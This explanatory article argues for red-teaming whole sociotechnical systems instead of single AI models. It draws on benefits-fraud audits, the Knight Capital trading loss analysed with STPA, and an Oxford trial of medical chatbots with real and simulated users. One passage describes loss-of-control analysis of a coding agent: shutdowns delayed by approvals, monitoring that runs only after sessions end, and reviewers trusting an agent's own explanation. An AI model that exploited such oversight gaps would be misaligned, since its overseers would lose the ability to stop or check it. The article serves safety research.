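# Red-teaming whole sociotechnical systems rather than individual AI models

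## What it means to test a whole system rather than a model

In red-teaming, a group of people called the red team attacks or challenges a system so that its owners learn how it fails. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a single model, and the testers usually type prompts into it. Red-teaming a whole sociotechnical system also tests the staff who act on the model's output, the older software connected to it, and the rules and organisations around them. Its methods come from safety engineering, finance, computer security and military planning as well as AI research.

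In a hypothetical public benefits agency, an AI model marks some incoming claims as suspect and passes the rest as sound. A caseworker sees each claim with the model's mark beside it and approves or refuses it. An old payment system sends out the money, and an appeals office corrects the errors that claimants contest. Real agencies resemble this one. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model since May 2022 to flag possibly fraudulent claims for advances of Universal Credit, a welfare payment, according to the National Audit Office (NAO) summary *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Dunton's *Digital and data challenges could hamper DWP's fraud strategy, NAO warns* quotes a minister as saying that a human always makes the final decision on fraud and error.

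The agency is a sociotechnical system, meaning a set of people, software, machines, rules and organisations that together produce an outcome. Money and incentives are also part of it. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that several American states have bought AI tools that flag problems in food-assistance cases, and that a new federal law will eventually make most states with payment error rates of 6% or more pay part of the cost of benefits. The national error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. A state that would have to pay has a reason to demand more proof from everyone whose case the software flags, and some eligible people may then go without food assistance even though the software hasn't changed.

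A model-level evaluation tests an AI model's outputs apart from the setting in which people use it. For example, the agency could run its model on several thousand old claims with known answers and count the mistakes. A system-level test also covers the people, software and organisations around the model. The agency might slip bad claims into the ordinary queue and count how many its caseworkers approve for payment.

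The two results can differ because of interaction failures, which are harmful outcomes caused by how parts affect one another. These can occur even when each part works as specified. Suppose the agency retrains its model every year on the appeals office's corrections. People wrongly refused payment will appeal, but those wrongly paid will not, so every correction changes a refusal to a payment. The model therefore grows more lenient each year, even though the appeals office decides every appeal correctly.

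### Why the error rates of the parts do not add up

Suppose the model misses 5% of bad claims in its own test, and a caseworker working without the model misses 10%. Suppose also that the agency never pays a claim the model has marked as suspect, so that a bad claim gets through only when both miss it. Then:

share of bad claims paid = (share the model misses) × (share the caseworker misses among those the model missed)

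Out of 10,000 bad claims, the model misses 500. If the caseworker's errors are independent of the model's, the caseworker misses a tenth of those, and 50 (0.5%) get through. But a caseworker who has learned to trust the model may approve a claim it has passed after only a glance. If that caseworker misses 80% of what the model missed, 400 (4%) get through, which is eight times as many with the same model and caseworker.

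Neither of the separate tests could have produced the 80% figure, because it describes how the caseworker handles one particular set of claims after seeing the model's mark. Trust in the model can raise this figure, but so can well-forged payslips that fool both the model and the caseworker. Working alone, the caseworker misses 1,000 of the 10,000 bad claims. Those 1,000 could include all of the 500 that the model misses or none of them, so individual error rates of 5% and 10% are compatible with any combined rate from zero to 5%. The remedy depends on the cause. If caseworkers trust the model too much, the agency can hide the mark until they have decided. If the same forgeries fool both, hiding the mark won't help, and the agency needs other evidence, such as a call to the employer.

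The assumption about suspect claims is also generous, because caseworkers sometimes overrule a correct warning. If they dismiss 2% of the 9,500 correct warnings, another 190 bad claims get through. The total with a trusting caseworker then rises to 590, or 5.9%, compared with 5% for the model alone. Adding a human reviewer would therefore make the agency slightly worse at stopping bad claims, though it may still spare some honest claimants a wrongful refusal.

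These figures are made up, but auditors have found real cases where a check on one part was weak evidence about the final decision. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), from the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, examined a tool that gathered blood pressure readings and prescriptions into a summary sheet for staff deciding disability claims. The sheets left out some readings and prescriptions and got other readings wrong. The department's own reviewers had reported 100% accuracy for sheets that the auditors found deficient, and a contractor later found deficiencies in every sheet it examined.

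The auditors also judged 16 of 60 claims decisions inaccurate, mainly because the office running the project had given staff guidance that differed from the department's claims manual, including on when the evidence was good enough to decide a claim without a medical examination. Better summary sheets alone would probably not have prevented most of those errors. The department's ordinary quality checks had found nothing wrong, but they covered only three of the project's 183 claims and so were unlikely to catch the errors. The review does not show how far staff trusted the sheets, so it gives no real-world figure for the 80%.

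A later review, VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), examined software that uses fixed rules, not an AI model, and can grant a survivor's claim without human involvement. It estimated that the software made 8,100 such decisions in a year. The evidence supported the grant in most cases, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or the accompanying letters had a legal or procedural deficiency, and at least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. Staff's separate quality checklist for automated claims mostly covered whether the software had extracted data correctly and followed its own rules. It left out much of what staff check in a claim decided by hand, such as whether the summary of evidence is complete. Software can pass such a check even if one of its rules is bad. The benefits administration objected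 to any suggestion that the two checklists should be identical, and the auditors replied that they wanted equal scrutiny, not necessarily the same list.

The evidence does not settle whether automation is making the department's decisions worse overall. In testimony reported by GovExec (2026), a senior official said that staff can look up whatever the department's evidence-gathering tool has missed, while a member of Congress said that people who help veterans file claims had the impression that errors were increasing. Department employees have since said that an automated tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits, according to *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026). The official's answer assumes that a busy claims processor will notice what is missing, which the arithmetic gives reason to doubt.

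Human review can also make it harder to measure how well a model performs. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* describes the DWP's own fairness analysis, which found that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, although those referrals were less likely to prove correct on human review. The model also made more referrals for people who were not UK nationals, but human decision-makers rejected the referred claims about as often as they did for UK nationals. That second result is reassuring only if the decision-makers judged the claims independently. If they relied on the referral, their agreement is weak evidence that the model was right.

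### From war games to prompts

The red in "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes how, early in the nineteenth century, the Prussian army took up Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams to challenge assumptions that intelligence analysts and planners had stopped questioning. Much of their work consisted of argument, such as building the best case for a rival interpretation of the evidence, or assuming that a plan had already failed and working out why.

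Computer security adopted the term and made it more literal. The US National Security Agency had red teams probing classified systems in the 1980s. The red team tries to break in, and a blue team of people or software defends the system. The attackers may look for flaws in code, send staff fake emails or try to get into a building. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from penetration testing, which looks for exploitable weaknesses in a given target. A security red team examines an organisation's technology, people and procedures together.

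The term lost much of that breadth when people applied it to generative AI. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by 2022 Anthropic was paying crowdworkers to write prompts that drew harmful answers from its models. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, red-teaming quickly became a normal step in releasing a model, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. They tried, for instance, to make a model confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that such prompting is closer to testing the limits of software than to emulating a real attack.

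Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and found that prompting had become the dominant method of red-teaming. Some people from security resented this use of their term. One said the job "was not to attack models" but to let people know when they needed a risk assessment. Others were content to let the term's meaning develop through experiment. Narrowing red-teaming to prompting also affects the data that testers produce. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which studied people who build red-teaming datasets, found that their ideas of risk lead them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is.

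### Macro-level and micro-level testing

Majumdar and colleagues want to restore the older breadth of red-teaming while keeping model testing, and they divide the work into two levels. Micro-level red-teaming focuses on the model. It aims to find the limits of what the model can do, produce unusual cases that expose unexpected behaviour, and discover the model's own risks before people depend on it. They draw its methods from interview research by Nanna Inie and colleagues, who catalogued 12 strategies and 35 techniques that people use against language models.

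Macro-level red-teaming covers the whole life of the system, in seven stages. For the benefits agency, a red team might raise questions like these:

| Stage | A question for the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does sorting claims need an AI model at all? |
| Design | Will caseworkers come to rely on the model's mark? |
| Data | Which kinds of claimant are rare in the old claims used for training? |
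| Development | Could someone tamper with the model or with a software library it needs? |
| Deployment | What happens to waiting claims if an update fails? |
| Maintenance | Would anyone notice if accuracy slipped a little every month? |
| Retirement | Which office procedures will still assume that the model exists? |

Findings at each level are meant to guide work at the other. If micro-level testers find that the model ignores handwritten notes, the agency may need to change how caseworkers treat claims that contain them. If macro-level testers learn that caseworkers skim every claim the model passes, micro-level testers should focus far more on claims the model wrongly passes than on those it wrongly flags. Majumdar and colleagues add what they call meta-level red-teaming, which coordinates the two levels and looks for risks that emerge only when models, people and their surroundings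 interact over time.

Macro-level work is broader than system-level testing. Much of it involves questioning plans before there is anything to run. Hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a design could cause harm, can start just as early. A system-level test, by contrast, has to put people and software, or stand-ins for them, through a series of events and record what happens.

The framework is a proposal. No trial has compared what model-level and system-level testing find, and researchers still dispute how much model-level testing misses. The proposal also acknowledges that practices from computer security may not carry over to AI systems, whose behaviour is probabilistic, and that the software needed to trace weaknesses across the parts of a large system does not yet exist.

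### Attack, stress and ordinary use

People often use "red-teaming" or "stress-testing" for three kinds of test that measure different things. In an adversarial test, someone tries to make the system fail. A red team at the benefits agency might submit forged claims, see which ones the model passes, and send more of the same. The model's 5% error rate is then a poor guide to how many forgeries it will pass, because the attackers choose the kinds of claims it misses. If every forgery gets past the model and a trusting caseworker misses 80% of them, the agency pays 80% of the forged claims. A successful attack proves that fraud can get through this way, but it doesn't show how many real fraudsters will find the same method.

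A stress test estimates the effects of a severe hypothetical shock, which need not involve an adversary. For example, a large employer might close, causing claims to triple in a week. Caseworkers would have a third of the usual time for each claim, so they would rely more on the model, while the payment system would fall behind and worried claimants would file duplicates. Those duplicates are a second-round effect, which is further damage caused by people's reactions to the first shock. The result holds only for the chosen shock and the testers' assumptions about how people would react.

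Trials under ordinary use measure what happens when typical people use the system for its normal purpose. Only this kind of test could show whether the agency's usual rate of missed claims is nearer 0.5% or 4%, and only if the caseworkers behave as they would on any other working day. It may reveal little about rare disasters, since a few hundred normal cases can easily contain none. AI red-teamers have also found this kind of test the hardest to fit into their work, and one practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

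## Finding where a system can fail: Knight Capital's trading loss of 2012

A red team testing a whole system has time to try only a fraction of the possible failures, and hazard analysis helps it choose which ones. The method is easiest to follow on a real failure that investigators have explained in detail. On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through about 45 minutes of faulty trading, with no AI model or attacker involved. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) case against the firm, describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

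### How Knight lost $460 million

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders ("parent" orders) into smaller ones ("child" orders) and sent those to exchanges.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had stopped trading once a running count of the shares traded showed that the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that count to an earlier point in the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

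In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new SMARS code to take part. The code was supposed to replace an old function, Power Peg, but it reused the flag, a yes/no setting, that had switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from July 27, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

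The first signs of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled." It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which sent out child orders continuously because it no longer had a count to tell it when to stop. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

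Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Technology staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

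By the time the orders stopped, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. It lost over $460 million on these positions. The faulty trades also moved market prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in the first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets (SEC, 2013).

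### Tests that Knight would have passed

A test of the new code alone would have passed, since seven servers ran it on real orders that morning and processed them correctly. Knight's safeguards had in effect passed a test too. In 2011 its compliance department listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm met the new rule. But the department didn't consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. One control, for example, capped the price of an order but didn't cover orders like these 212, which had come in before the market opened for the opening auction.

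The SEC found, however, that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing count, and that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the whole event. Knight is therefore not a pure example of an interaction failure, since one of the interacting parts was broken. But a tester in 2012 had little reason to examine a function that nobody intended to use, and the broken part became dangerous only when a reused flag, an incomplete installation and live orders were combined. This problem is common with legacy software, meaning old programs that an organisation still runs or has never removed. Staff test what they are changing, while the old code can depend on arrangements they have forgotten.

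Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend disaster-recovery exercise after the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system concerned and added a line to a checklist, but it did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from any of its systems, whatever the cause.

### Leveson's accident theory

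Traditional safety analysis divides a system into parts, estimates how often each will fail and combines the estimates. This works if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together. The caseworker behaves differently when paired with the AI model, only glancing at whatever it has passed, and the Power Peg code behaved differently once Knight had moved its count of executed shares elsewhere.

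Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, developed an alternative theory of accidents, set out in *Engineering a Safer World*. It treats safety as a problem of control. Each system must stay within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and people, software, managers and regulators all help to enforce them. An accident happens when that control is inadequate, whether or not any part has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of rental cars on Washington state ferries. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The device worked as its designers intended, but the motion of the ferries triggered it, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks arrived.

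System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this theory into a procedure with four steps.

### The four steps at Knight

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first list the losses that stakeholders want to avoid. For Knight, these would include losing its capital and harming other investors. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss if outside conditions were bad enough. Knight's hazards include sending orders that no customer's order justifies and holding positions larger than its capital can support. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming particular parts or causes at this stage because it makes others easy to overlook. For example, analysts who named "the new code fails" as a hazard could have missed what went wrong at Knight, where the new code did not fail.

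Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that Knight must not send orders beyond what its customers have asked for. A second constraint is that if Knight does send such orders, it must detect them and stop. The firm's narrow response to the 2011 loss left it without an effective way to meet the second constraint.

The second step is to draw a diagram of the system's controllers, which can be people, programs or whole departments. Arrows going down show their commands, and arrows going up show the feedback they receive. Each controller has a "process model," its picture of the state of whatever it controls, and feedback keeps that picture accurate. In Knight's diagram, technicians control the software on the servers, SMARS controls the flow of orders to exchanges, and senior staff supervise the trading. Several upward arrows are missing or weak. Technicians received no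 confirmation that all eight servers matched, and SMARS received no message that a parent order was complete. Senior staff had a screen that lagged and no automatic way to stop orders when a position passed its limit.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts next go through every command in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could create a hazard.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example at Knight |
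|---|---|
| A controller does not give a command that the situation requires | A technician does not install the new code on a server that will receive flagged orders |
| A controller gives a command that creates a hazard | Staff remove the new code from a server while flagged orders are arriving and Power Peg can still run |
| A controller gives a safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff halt SMARS about 45 minutes after the faulty orders begin |
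| A controller stops an action too soon or continues it for too long | SMARS keeps sending child orders after it has filled the parent order |

Every entry has to include the circumstances that make the command unsafe. Removing new code, for instance, is often the right response to a fault. A training exercise at the STAMP Workshop (2026) modelled staff who go back to the previous version of the software whenever errors coincide with a new one. This works only if the previous version is safe to run. At Knight, errors did coincide with a new version, but going back to the previous one made matters worse.

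Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might occur. A controller may break down, follow a bad rule, receive a bad instruction or have a false picture of the system. A correct command may also fail to take effect. For the removal of the new code, an analyst might write: "Faulty orders begin on the day of a new release. Technicians cannot see which version each server is running and conclude that the new code is to blame. They remove it, and flagged orders start Power Peg on more servers." The SEC does not report what Knight's technicians believed, but a scenario needs only to be possible. This one suggests fixes such as deleting the old code before reusing its flag, displaying the version on each server, and telling staff to disconnect a malfunctioning router before trying to repair it.

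These steps are easy to fill in for someone who already knows what went wrong. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons of methods, analysts examined systems without knowing about an accident that had already happened, and only STPA found the cause. That would show that STPA can work without hindsight, but they developed the method themselves, and the handbook gives no details of those comparisons.

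### Two red-team tasks for the benefits agency

At the benefits agency, the losses are eligible people going without money and ineligible people receiving public money. The control diagram includes the model, the caseworkers, the payment system, the appeals office, and the technicians and managers who decide which version of the model to use. Two notable unsafe control actions would be the payment system paying a claim before a caseworker has approved it and managers continuing to use a model that has become too lenient.

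The first could happen much as Knight's loss did. Suppose developers store the model's "sound" mark in a spare field of the old payment system, and that field once meant "pay without further checks." If one payment server misses the update, it will pay every claim the model marks "sound." A red team could recreate this on a copy of the agency's systems by leaving the old software on one server and submitting several hundred invented claims. It would count the payments made without approval, time how long staff took to notice, and record whether they first halted payments or reinstalled an earlier version.

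The second comes from retraining the model on appeals each year, which gives the agency no feedback about wrongful payments. The red team could retrain a copy of the model on the latest appeals and submit it to the managers who approve new versions. The agency passes if its usual checks show that the copy lets through more bad claims and someone has the authority to reject it. The exercise would include a test of the model's accuracy, but its main purpose would be to find out whether anyone at the agency runs such a test on the right claims and acts on the result.

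### What STPA has found in AI systems

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest recent parallel to Knight. It analyses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software over many steps, inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. In its diagram, three controllers sit above the company's code: the agent, the engineers who use it and the staff responsible for safety and security. One unsafe control action occurs when the safety staff shut the agent down too late. They may see the problem in time but need approvals that take too long, or the warning may sit in a queue. The shutdown command works in both cases, as Knight's means of stopping its orders presumably did.

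Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. The first, FRAM, examines how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to a failure. Using it, they noted that Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring their agents after a session ends, so a warning may arrive after the company has accepted the agent's code. They also found that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code may confirm what the agent meant to do instead of checking what it did. The second method, STECA, is used to find gaps in early plans, and they applied it to published safety frameworks and regulations. These documents named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment before an audit, but nobody with the matching authority to cut it back.

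They argue that evaluations of the model would have missed all of this. That is hard to dispute for the late shutdown, because the time a company takes to approve a shutdown is not a property of its model. But they ran no model evaluations for comparison. They also had no access to a company's internal records, so someone may well hold the authority that the public documents leave unassigned. Their findings identify possible failures, and they say developers should check each one against the controls they actually have in place.

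Others have applied STPA to physical AI systems. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, mention that the US Air Force took a week or two to apply it before flight tests of an aircraft flown by AI. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it to a robot that assists with breast screening, where mistimed actions or poor coordination between person and machine could cause an accident even if every component works correctly.

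It is less clear whether STPA finds everything that older methods find. Leveson and Thomas say it did in every comparison, and that it also found many more scenarios. But the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* compares STPA with failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each part of a system could fail, and concludes that the two focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes. Knight could have used both. STPA would have directed attention to the missing feedback, and a complete inventory of the code on each server would have revealed Power Peg.

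### How far two analysts agree

Two teams analysing the same system tend to agree on the losses and hazards but differ on how they might come about. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, ran an exercise on an AI-controlled group of surveillance drones supervised by one person. A blue team used a security version of STPA to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A red team with incomplete knowledge of the design used a modified version to plan attacks. Both teams identified the same four losses and most of the same hazards, although the blue team did not identify that a drone might become uncontrollable. The red team then proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 were at least partly successful in the exercise.

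Some of that gap reflects the teams' different jobs and information, so it isn't a precise measure of how much analysts disagree. Still, it suggests that a defender's own list of scenarios is incomplete, and that a separate red team is worth having even after a careful analysis. The teams also could not determine by analysis alone whether the defences would work against one attack designed to confuse the drones' image recognition, and concluded that someone would have to try it.

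Language models could make second opinions easier to get, but their answers are hard to compare. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which models from five vendors carry out STPA. The tool first compared items by their labels, and it reported total disagreement when two models had given the same controller different names. Matching items by shared words helped but still missed many paraphrases, and matching them by meaning raised measured agreement by another 43 to 61 percentage points. Measured agreement therefore depends heavily on what counts as the same hazard. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini each produced on their own, though newer models may do better.

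Skill in the method matters as well. Thomas and Young audited a government-funded project that had spent years applying STPA to an important information system. They scored the project against an industry standard for STPA, and it received zero on 57 of the 70 items. The engineers were talented, but they had no formal training in STPA, no experienced person to guide them and no plan for reviewing their work. In the team's defence, the standard appeared only in March 2025. The audit is good evidence that people can use the vocabulary of STPA without doing the analysis. But Thomas helped develop STPA, and if every disappointing project is blamed on bad execution, no project can be evidence against the method.

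McCormack, Read and Hulme's *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* gives STPA some independent support. Four analysts each applied a different method to the same hypothetical workplace, and the researchers scored the results against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false-alarm rate. However, because only one analyst used each method, STPA's results may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method.

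### The diagram and the missing probabilities

STPA's results depend on a diagram that someone has to draw, and critics can fairly object to this. Leveson and Thomas reply that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference. An analyst who draws a command as feedback will overlook it in the third step, but in the fourth will consider what happens when that feedback is late or missing and arrive at the same scenario. This is a good answer for arrows that point the wrong way, but not for things the analyst leaves out. Leveson and Thomas also advise starting with a simple diagram and adding detail later. An analyst who drew SMARS as a single box and stopped there would have missed that its eight servers could run different code. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would produce different diagrams and hazards. They see the method's advantage as leaving a record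 of those judgements that others can challenge.

The other common complaint is that STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which applied STPA to a form of radiotherapy, lists this among the method's limitations, along with the time it takes. An agency with 200 scenarios and the budget for ten tests has to rank the scenarios. The radiotherapy analysts chose those that most interested the local department and acknowledged this was subjective.

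Leveson and Thomas answer that software and people do not fail at random the way worn metal does, so a probability would be false precision. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected one kind of failure once in 10 million flight hours; two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Carlucci and colleagues also refused to rank their hazards, because the public record has no data on how often such events occur. They leave the ranking to companies with their own incident histories. An MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), proposes a compromise in which analysts rank scenarios using the effectiveness of the available safeguards in place of probability.

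The reply is convincing for an event like Knight's. Nobody in July 2012 could have given a meaningful probability that a technician would miss one server, that the server would hold a broken function from 2003 and that a reused flag would start it. The reply is weaker for everyday events such as caseworkers' mistakes, because an agency can measure how often those happen.

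## Medical chatbots tested alone and with the public: the Oxford trial

Researchers can study how people's everyday mistakes combine with a model's by giving ordinary users a task, letting them consult the model, and comparing their answers with those the model gives alone. In a study led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues did this with medical advice between August and October 2024. *Nature Medicine* published their results in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Chatbots were by then passing medical licensing exams, and some people had proposed them as a "new front door" to healthcare.

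### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario gave the patient's symptoms and medical history, along with some irrelevant details about the patient's life. The doctors revised them until they agreed on which of five courses of action was best for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

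The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3 and one with Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

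The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models and asked the same two questions. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models managed under 34.5% and under 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did, and it did better on conditions, naming a relevant one in 47% of cases, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

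The gap between models and users is much clearer for identifying conditions than for choosing a course of action. Llama 3 chose the right course of action only 48.8% of the time on its own, and its lead over its users could be due to chance. The scoring may also have widened the gap on conditions, because a model that lists several possibilities has several chances to match the doctors' list, while participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. This doesn't affect the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, since the researchers scored both groups' answers the same way.

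### Where the right answers went missing

The researchers also searched every conversation for the conditions that the model had mentioned. This divides the loss into two steps.

| Cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
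| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred largely because users left things out. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case, and another recommended calling the Australian emergency number.

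The second loss was larger for all three models. Even when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, users left it out of their final answers nearly half the time or more. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if users had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

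Two participants given the headache scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The correct diagnosis was a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency because the two messages were so similar. But only the participant whom GPT-4o sent to emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly. In *Medical chatbots*, the biostatistician Lumley (2026) notes that a sudden onset and a stiff neck are both signs of something very serious, so the other participant had also given GPT-4o a reason for concern. Lumley adds that doctors learn which questions to ask people who don't know what matters. Asking how the headache began could have brought out the missing detail.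 This is close to a pure interaction failure, since GPT-4o could recognise the emergency from a fuller description and the participant could not have known which detail to add.

### Exam questions and simulated users

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so the researchers checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the results. The first used MedQA, a standard set of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on a topic with its users' results on the matching scenario. Exam scores and user results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Some topics had few questions (six on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, for example), so chance may have hidden a weak relationship.

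The second test replaced the participants with a language model, GPT-4o. The researchers told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three chatbots, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. They also varied far less, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

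The simulation also did not show which scenarios real people would find hard. If it had predicted this perfectly, real users' scores would have risen by 10 percentage points for every 10-point rise in simulated users' scores. For choosing a course of action, they rose by only 2 to 3 points, or about 6 at the top of the margins of error. For identifying conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores.

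This matters for automated system tests in which one model talks to another. These tests replace the layperson, who was part of both losses in the Oxford trial, with a model that has plenty of medical knowledge and is only instructed to act as if it had none. The conversation still looks like a system-level test because it has many turns and can include the software and rules around the chatbot.

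Simulated users have also been poor predictors of how real users fare in customer service. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that handles orders for an online shop. The researchers ran the agent five times on each task with a simulated customer, chose 18 tasks with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and then asked people to do the same tasks. The average success rate was 45.2% for American participants, close to the 50% in simulation, but the results for particular groups of tasks differed more. Tasks that had always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and those that had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation did so 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this difference is probably chance, because each task was simulated only five times.

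The average also combined groups of customers with different results. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation was less accurate for the second group. The agent's success rate on the full set of shop tasks also ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% when Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer.

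A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), compared 31 user simulators with 451 people. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and showed less frustration and ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with simulators than with real people.

Simulated users can still find faults cheaply, since a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a simulated patient could give it to a real one. They are much less useful for estimating how often something goes wrong. The benefits agency, for instance, could not learn how often its caseworkers approve a claim after only a glance just by having a language model play them. It would first need to check the simulation against a sample of real caseworkers, and the check would hold only for similar staff and claims.

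### Objections to the trial

The researchers paid participants £2.25 each to act as patients, and the participants weren't ill or frightened themselves. Real patients would have more reason to try hard and could describe sensations that no scenario mentions. But they might be in pain or panicking, and they wouldn't have a doctor's written account of their symptoms, as the participants did. So it's hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. The control group was acting too, which makes the comparison between groups more trustworthy than any single percentage.

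Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that she found the comparison with the models alone "somewhat misleading" because people with expertise had probably written the queries. The models did receive complete descriptions written by doctors, which few patients could write, so the 94.9% is a poor estimate of what a chatbot would achieve for a patient. But this supports the case for testing with users, because exam-style evaluations also give the model a complete description.

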